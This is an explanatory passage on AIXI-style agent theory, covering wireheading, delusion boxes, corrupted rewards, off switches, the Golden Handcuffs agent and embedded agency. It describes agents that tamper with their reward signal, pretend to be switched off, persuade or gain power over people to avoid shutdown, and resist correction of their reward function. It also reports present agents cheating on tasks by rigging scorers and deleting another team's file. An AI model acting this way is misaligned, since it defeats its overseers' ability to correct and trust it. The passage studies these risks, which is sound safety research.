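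With more realistic assumptions, a much smaller probability is enough. Suppose honest work gives a reward of 0.7 per step, the box gives 1, and looking for it takes 10 steps without reward, after which the agent either has the box or goes back to work. Over 100 steps, honest work earns 70. Searching earns 90 if there is a box and 63 if there isn't, so it has the higher expected reward when the chance of a box is above about 26%. Over 1,000 steps, the figures are 700, 990 and 693, and the threshold falls to about 2.4%. A longer horizon makes the agent explore more, as in Hutter's theory, and here exploring includes looking for ways to cheat.

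A higher reward for honest work, by contrast, makes searching less worthwhile. If honest work earns 0.95 per step, searching is never better over 100 steps, because even a successful search earns a total of 90, compared with 95 for honest work. Over 1,000 steps, searching has the higher expected reward only if its chance of success is above about 19%.

Hibbard (2012) commented in *Model-based Utility Functions* that Ring and Orseau's arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". Ring and Orseau had said much the same, and labelled their results "statements" and "arguments". Their case against the reward-seeking agent only compares two sums, so it hardly needs a full proof. It also doesn't depend on the universal prior, so it applies to any agent that plans to maximise a reward signal and believes it can rewrite that signal.

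Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proved that for some horizons such an agent eventually explores its world optimally, and described it as needing no teacher. The lack of a teacher also limits it as a remedy for reward cheating, because nobody can assign it a task such as curing a disease or driving a car, and nothing in its definition stops it from damaging what it studies.

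### When the agent can lose its own code

An agent that has a delusion box and cannot die loses nothing by using the box. Orseau and Ring's companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, drops the assumption that agents cannot die and lets them rewrite their own code. An agent can then change itself so much that it no longer pursues its original aim, which amounts to death. In the paper's Simpleton Gambit, the environment offers an agent a reward for turning itself into a simpleton. If the reward is large enough, a pure reward-seeker has no reason to refuse, because its utility function places no value on its intelligence.

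In the delusion box paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment overwrite the agent's code. They compared the reward-seeking agent with a "survival agent", which values only keeping its original code. In their simplest case, the environment can replace the agent with a simpleton that always acts the same way and sets the box to show a reward of 0, whereas the original agent sets it to 1. The reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the best reward-seeking agent behaves like the best survival agent.

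Here the agent hacks its reward first and then wants to survive so that it can keep collecting reward, whereas Hutter expected the wish to survive to keep AIXI from hacking its reward. His comparison with drugs also fails, because the reward-seeking agent changes only its reward number and can still reason clearly and watch the world for threats.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because to use the box they must replace everything they see, which leaves them unable to see danger coming. Ring and Orseau suggested that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and only then use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent becomes more timid when it can die, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it.

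*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) extended this work. It starts from AIXI, which is fully separate from its environment, and describes a range of agents that are partly inside theirs and the ways each could wirehead.

### Caring about the world instead of the signal

As a remedy, Hibbard proposed that an agent first infer a model of the world from its observations and actions, then calculate utility from the state of that model. He based this on how he thought about his dogs, which he believed were resting in the kitchen although he couldn't see them. He cared about the dogs themselves, so a device that showed him happy dogs would only make it harder to look after them.

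Hibbard tested the idea on a small example. The environment has three hidden on-off variables that normally run through a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance at each step that one of them flips unexpectedly. The agent sees two of the variables and earns utility by matching the third. It can overwrite what it sees, but then it misses the unexpected flips and loses track of the variable it has to match. He proved that once this agent has learned the correct model, it won't delude itself.

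The proof covers only this example, not a general class of agents. It also depends on the 1% chance, because in a fully predictable world an agent with a perfect model no longer needs to observe anything and so loses nothing by deluding itself. The designer also has to describe what the agent should care about before anyone knows what its model will look like. Hibbard suggested giving the agent names, pictures or other descriptions to match against the model, but if nothing in the model matches, the agent fails. He thought designers knew enough about the physical world to make this work.

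His defence in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* was that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair reply about accuracy, but even an accurate model doesn't determine which part of the model the agent should value.

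An agent that learns what to value from people could also change those people. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls this "corrupting the reward generator". Hibbard proposed judging later outcomes by people's earlier values, so that the agent would gain nothing by making people easier to please.

### Treating reward as evidence

It is hard to write a correct utility function by hand for a vague goal such as making people happy. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to keep the convenience of rewards without making them the agent's goal. Their agent assumes there is a true utility function it doesn't know, and treats each reward as evidence about it.

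This isn't enough by itself, because an agent can tamper with evidence. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess agent considers two possible utility functions. One, with probability 2/3, assigns −1 to a loss, and the other, with probability 1/3, assigns +1. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second function fits that report, so the agent concludes that its loss is worth 1. Everitt and Hutter showed that without a further rule, the new agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does.

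The rule they added compares two predictions of the reward. The agent can predict from its knowledge of the sensor that a rigged sensor will certainly report 1. But it should expect, from its beliefs about utility, only a 1/3 probability of receiving a reward of 1 for a loss. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action could lead to, so it may not rig the sensor to report 1.

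Everitt and Hutter proved that among the permitted actions, the agent gains nothing by manipulating its evidence. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. The agent can still learn from what it observes. For example, seeing milk in the fridge should change anyone's belief about whether there is milk inside, but deciding to look shouldn't.

They also ran a toy experiment with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. The ordinary reward-maximiser always picked a state whose sensor reported the maximum. The new agent took only permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with an accurate sensor.

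The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, so it doesn't yet apply to an agent like AIXI, which acts many times. The two sets of predictions must also agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to guarantee this in general. The rule still allows some delusion, such as a sensor stuck at 0 in the chess example. Everitt and Hutter relied on the agent having no reason to choose such a setting.

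### Corrupted rewards and off switches

In 2017 Everitt, Victoria Krakovna, Orseau, Hutter and Legg asked what an agent can do when tampering or a faulty sensor makes its reward signal wrong in some states. If the agent learns about each state only from the reward it receives there, it may be unable to tell a very good state from a broken sensor. They proved that without further assumptions, every policy has a worst case at least half as bad as the worst possible result. One remedy is to let the agent also learn about a state while it is somewhere else, for example from a person's description, but this requires enough reliable sources. Another is to choose at random among high-reward states instead of taking the highest, which helps only if corrupted states are rare.

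Everitt, Hutter, Krakovna and Ramana Kumar later used causal diagrams to trace how an agent could influence its own reward. They separated tampering with the reward function, the program that calculates the reward, from tampering with the information it receives. To address the first problem, they had the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting the function so that everything scores 1, because it still uses the current function to judge the results. But such an agent may also protect its current function from designers who want to correct a mistake. An agent that plans as though the function will never change has no such incentive, but its plans can go wrong when the function does change. To address tampering with information, they based rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world, an approach that is close to Hibbard's and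 requires beliefs that designers can interpret.

In 2016, Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how an operator can interrupt an agent without teaching it to avoid or prevent interruptions. If people stop a robot whenever it goes outside in the rain, it loses reward and may learn to stay indoors, or to keep people away from the switch that stops it. Their "safely interruptible" agents learn as if the interruptions were not part of the task. Q-learning already has this property, because it estimates the value of the best next action even when someone forces the agent to take another one. They also showed how to give the property to an ideal, uncomputable agent in deterministic environments.

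An interruptible agent may still wirehead, but it has less reason to stop people from intervening. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a weakness in related designs in which the agent plans as if its off switch did nothing. If it learns that people will scrap an agent that ignores the switch, it may pretend to be off when they press it. Pretending reduces its reward, so it may try to persuade people or gain power over them to avoid having to pretend.

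### Would advanced agents intervene?

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that the problem also affects agents other than AIXI. They imagined a box that displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen: the reward is the number on the box, or the reward is whatever number the camera sees. An agent that plans well will find it worthwhile to test which is right, for instance by putting a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward then goes up, and the agent learns that it should control the camera.

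Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent would then keep seeking energy and security, because a little more of either always makes it slightly less likely that someone will remove the paper. It would therefore compete with people for resources and, if capable enough, win. The assumptions they list include that the agent can form hypotheses at least as well as a person, that it has no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers intended, and that testing the explanations takes little effort.

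One reply came from Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, who argued in 2022 that reward in ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, and that a system trained this way need not form the goal of getting reward. A system that never tried tampering with its reward during training might never develop the goal of doing so. This is a strong objection to treating every trained system as a small AIXI, but it doesn't affect the argument about AIXI itself, which by definition predicts its rewards and chooses the plan with the most predicted reward. Researchers still disagree about the extent to which more capable systems will come to plan this way.

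Another reply is to change the agent so that one of the assumptions fails, as Cohen and Aram Ebtekar did with the Golden Handcuffs agent.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is a version of AIXI whose actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior allows for rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain and a great deal to lose from trying a new scheme. This is an extreme version of the highly rewarded agent that had no reason to look for a delusion box.

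For any simple event that has never happened, the universal prior includes programs in which everything continues as before until the event occurs, after which the reward is −*L* forever. No past observation can rule these programs out. If *L* is 999, a 0.2% chance of this outcome lowers the agent's expected value from at most 1 to −1 or below. At that point a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted AI system, takes over.

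Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. The chance that such a period begins is 1 in 10 at step 1,000 and 1 in 100 at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also proved that if *L* is large enough, the agent's own planning never brings about a given simple event before a mentor has done so. If the event is a way of seizing the reward signal, and no mentor ever does it, the agent's planning won't either. The required *L* doubles with every bit needed to describe the event, and for a 20-bit description it is about a million times an unspecified constant.

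One drawback of the guarantee is that the agent may be unable to achieve anything its mentors can't, because it can't tell a good new event from a bad one. If a mentor makes a catastrophic mistake even once, the guarantee no longer protects against that mistake. The agent is also uncomputable. It might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might then be unable to stop that successor. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can imitate the design, but they haven't tested it in experiments.

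### Cheating by present systems

Present AI systems do cheat on tasks, at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the tracker's rates as ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of this cheating, such as tampering with the program that scores the work, resembles wireheading. But one agent freed up disk space by deleting a file that another team was still using, and an agent can take a shortcut like that without any plan to control its reward.

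## Uncomputability, the choice of prior and the agent's place in the world, 2009 to 2026

No computer can run AIXI, its behaviour depends on the reference machine that defines simplicity, and it treats itself as separate from the world it acts in. Critics have objected to each of these properties, and Hutter and his students did much of the research on how serious the objections are.

### Why no program can compute AIXI

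Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. An environment could then run the same program to predict each action. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts. Once the agent does anything else, the reward is 1 at every step from then on. This environment is computable, so AIXI assigns it some weight, say one in a million.

AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, so as it keeps receiving zeros, the average reward it expects from continuing falls towards 0. The reward it expects from doing something else stays at one in a million or more, because everything it has seen is consistent with this environment. AIXI must therefore eventually do something else, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions. Leike and Hutter (2015) used this argument in *On the Computability of AIXI* to prove that AIXI is uncomputable on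 every reference machine.

Some uncomputable things are harder than others. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can print a series of guesses that gets as close as anyone likes to the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has. Leike and Hutter argued that an ideal agent has to be at least limit-computable to guide practical research, because ordinary programs can't even approach anything harder. Above that level, a program needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that knows whether any given program ever stops. They proved that the following is enough for each version of AIXI:

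| Version of AIXI | Always takes the best action | Stays within a small margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | Limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable |
| Endless life, original definition | Limit-computable with a stronger oracle | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |
| Endless life, revised definition | Limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable |

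The columns differ because actions can tie exactly. A program can refine its estimates of two actions' values forever without confirming that they are equal, but an agent that accepts a small loss doesn't need to know whether they are.

The original definition for an agent with an infinite lifetime is harder to compute because it counts only rewards in futures that never end, and some programs stop producing output. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and nothing more in a world that never ends. The original agent chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward, so the agent chooses the first, and a nearly optimal version becomes limit-computable.

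### Is the rest only computation?

Limit-computability doesn't limit how long a good guess takes. Many researchers think that the hard part of intelligence is acting well with limited time and memory, which AIXI's definition leaves out. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), even Wyeth, an AIXI enthusiast, no longer believed that the theory could deal with this problem directly. An agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad, so a theory of that agent can't explain how to use them well. Wyeth thought that studying approximations of AIXI might still bring progress.

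Hutter, who saw reducing AI to computational questions as progress, replied that a theory can be complete without being easy to compute. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), he compared AIXI to quantum electrodynamics, which in principle covers all of chemistry. The comparison also shows that a complete theory can leave much undone, since chemists can't calculate most reactions directly from quantum electrodynamics and had to find workable approximations.

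In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya, Hutter and their colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such approximations in neural networks. They ran random programs on a universal Turing machine and trained networks to predict the output. Solomonoff's predictor would be the best possible for such data if the programs had no time limit, but any real experiment needs one. Larger networks came closer to Solomonoff's predictor, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence.

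A year earlier, several of the same researchers had used Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, to compress other kinds of data, which a model can do well only if it predicts them well. Chinchilla compressed image patches to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the standard format PNG, and speech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. These figures exclude the size of the model, which is far larger than the files. Both experiments support Hutter's view for prediction, but neither approximates planning, the other half of AIXI's formula.

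### Bad universal priors

Changing the reference machine changes the number of mistakes Solomonoff's predictor makes by at most a constant. Hutter had no such theorem for AIXI, and Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that none is possible. They rigged the machine that defines AIXI's prior, whereas Hibbard had rigged the one used to score agents.

Leike and Hutter's construction starts from any computable policy, however bad. They describe an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. A suitable reference machine gives this environment a very large weight. Every other environment keeps some weight, so the prior is still universal. Leike and Hutter called it the dogmatic prior because the agent keeps following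 an arbitrary policy to avoid the punishment it expects for departing from it.

Suppose the doctrine is to idle, which gives a reward of 0.1 per step. The agent's prior assigns a weight of 0.99 to a world where deviating gives 0 forever, and 0.01 to a world where deviating gives 1 per step. The expected reward per step is 0.1 for idling and 0.01 for deviating, so the agent idles. Both worlds give the same reward for idling, so receiving it doesn't change the weights, and the agent idles forever even if the second world is the real one.

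A longer horizon usually makes AIXI more willing to explore. Here a failed test eliminates all future reward, so no horizon is long enough to make testing worthwhile. The agent would deviate from idling only if idling gave a reward of less than 0.01. If it could return to idling after a failed test, one test would be worthwhile at any horizon longer than eleven steps.

The same trick works in simple tasks. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the doctrine is a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI then averages 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. With a horizon of one step it predicts well, because later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

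Leike and Hutter also built an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Its reference machine scrambles the agent's actions in every possible way and gives each scrambling equal weight. All policies then have the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

### What happened to the optimality claims

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates it by doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing. To dominate a given policy, a rival would have to do better in some environment, so the two must choose different actions after some history. A computable environment can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the given policy's action and 0 forever otherwise.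 The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't dominate.

The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent holds only when its prior is based on the same machine used to score the agents. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, whichever machine is used for scoring. The scoring machine can also be chosen so that a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

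One reply is that nobody would choose such a machine, but this requires a definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to find one through a stable weighting of machines based on how easily they simulate one another. He failed because no such weighting exists.

Another proposal is to require that an ordinary machine and the candidate can simulate each other with short programs. This rules out the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since its machine needs an extra bit for every step of the agent's life. The requirement is much less effective against dogmatic priors. Ordinary programs need only about four extra bits to run on a dogmatic machine that makes the agent follow a given policy whenever it expects a value above 0.1 from doing so. The length of the program that simulates the dogmatic machine on an ordinary one depends mainly on the length of the policy's description, which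 is very short for a policy such as "do nothing".

### Guarantees for agents that explore

AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, whatever the prior. But an agent needs to explore more than AIXI does to learn about actions it would otherwise avoid. Tor Lattimore, another student of Hutter's, designed an agent called BayesExp that adds bursts of exploration. The gap between its expected reward and the best still available, averaged over time, shrinks to zero in every computable environment for any reference machine.

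An agent using Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, explores by picking one environment at random according to its current weights, acting for a while as if that environment were real, then picking again. In the idling example, it picks the generous world about once in a hundred draws, deviates, and finds out which world it is in. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), by Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter, proves that the method's expected reward approaches the best available. If the agent can always recover from its mistakes, its average loss per step compared with the best policy also shrinks to zero.

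Without that condition, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If deviating really leads to 0 for ever, the Thompson sampler will eventually deviate. Every policy then earns 0, so the sampler's is as good as any other. Leike and Hutter pointed out that an agent can meet such standards by entering traps, and that BayesExp takes actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The Golden Handcuffs agent instead uses the threat of endless punishment as a safety device and leaves exploration to its mentors.

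### An agent outside its world

AIXI's model class contains only lower semicomputable environments, whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than that, so the class excludes AIXI itself and any world that contains a second AIXI. Solomonoff's theorem guarantees accurate predictions only when the true environment is in the class.

AIXI also assumes that nothing in the environment can change how it chooses actions. Wyeth gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. An AIXI-like robot would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its actions without predicting whether it will carry them out.

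These gaps became a starting point for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which had given Legg a prize. Its researchers work on agent foundations, the basic theory of what an agent is, and wanted a theory that would apply to a superintelligent machine made of ordinary parts. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant accepted that AIXI describes one aspect of a realistic agent, its learning from evidence, but argued that an agent inside its world faces problems "different in kind", such as reasoning about itself. Wyeth replied that MIRI had set a very demanding standard, since a full theory of such agents would amount to a design for superintelligence.

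The obvious repair is to let AIXI predict its own actions and observations as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tested this on a trivial environment in which the reward always equals the last action. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, the agent never becomes sure of the next reward, because it keeps giving some probability to the sequence ending. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes the problem in every deterministic computable environment. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence of actions itself.

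### Reflective oracles

Game theorists had met the same difficulty in 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about each other. Each player needs a "grain of truth", meaning it must give some probability to what the others really do. But the best reply to a set of strategies often lies outside that set. If each player simulates the others, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and so on without end, so neither ever chooses a move.

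In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano solved this problem with an oracle that programs can consult about each other. A program can ask whether another will output 1 with a probability above, say, 0.3, even if the other program uses the same oracle. A program could try to force a contradiction by asking which output it is more likely to produce, then producing the other. The oracle avoids this by giving each answer half the time, at random. The program then outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability, so neither answer is wrong. The oracle may randomise only when the probability exactly equals the threshold, so a program can still find any probability as precisely as it likes by asking about one threshold after another.

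An agent that uses the oracle can consider every program that uses the oracle, including copies of itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, applied this to agents that use Thompson sampling. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, improved the proofs and solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which the earlier paper had not fully solved. In any computable game, even one whose rules the players don't know, the probability that each player is within a small margin of its best reply approaches 1. This is close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy.

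Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so agents that use them are too. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider AIXI with a reflective oracle easier to approximate than the original AIXI. But all the agents must share the same oracle, and they still have unlimited computing power.

The oracle also improves prediction. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the one before it, and the remaining bits follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this pattern, for the same reason that Wyeth and Hutter's agent can fail. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that a predictor with the oracle learns such partial patterns, including ones that hold only with some probability. The proof constructs a rival predictor that follows the pattern where it applies and copies the original predictor's forecasts everywhere else. With the oracle,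 the predictor's hypotheses include this rival, so its total loss can exceed the rival's by only a limited amount.

### The agents of 2025 and 2026

Wyeth used the oracle to build an agent that predicts its own actions and observations together. It looks for the best next action but treats its later actions as events to predict. The cleaning robot could therefore learn that it misbehaves in certain rooms and avoid them. The agent's choices become nearly optimal if the environment and the hardware faults are computable with the oracle and every action always has at least some fixed probability.

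The drawback is that the agent may not trust itself. Wyeth describes an agent that wants to reach another island and swims very well, but knows that once in the water it could choose to sink. If it isn't sure that it will choose to swim, it may never jump in, and so never find out. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated.

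*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper co-written by Hutter, studies how such agents act when they meet others like themselves. Its agent holds beliefs about whole universes that include it, so its own choice is evidence about what similar agents will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players might get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the agent expects the other player to make the same choice with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 3*p* from cooperating and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) from defecting. It therefore cooperates when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%, and certainly does so with an exact copy.

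Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, and defecting earns more reward whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that similarity between agents is a real feature of the world that a good predictor should use. They proved that an agent with the universal prior always sees some connection between its own behaviour and its environment, because one short program can describe two similar agents.

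Their main theorem assumes a grain of truth, which they obtain with reflective oracles. The agents then converge to a state in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs. They may still fail to cooperate, and their beliefs may be wrong about actions that nobody takes.

AIXI and its established successors all build a model of the environment, while many practical learning systems, such as Q-learning, estimate the value of actions directly. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced AIQI, the first agent of this second type proved to be near-optimal in general environments. AIQI predicts how much reward will follow each possible action over a fixed number of steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random a small fraction of the time. The result of an action takes many steps to arrive, so AIQI runs several predictors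 in rotation, and each learns the outcome of its last prediction before making the next.

Kim and Lee proved that AIQI's expected reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best still available. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can do this for margins below a quarter of the reward range. The rewards AIQI predicts depend on its own future behaviour, so the proof also assumes a grain of truth, which reflective oracles again provide. But AIQI never stops taking random actions, so it can fall into the same traps as a Thompson sampler, and the guarantee covers only the reward that remains possible afterwards.
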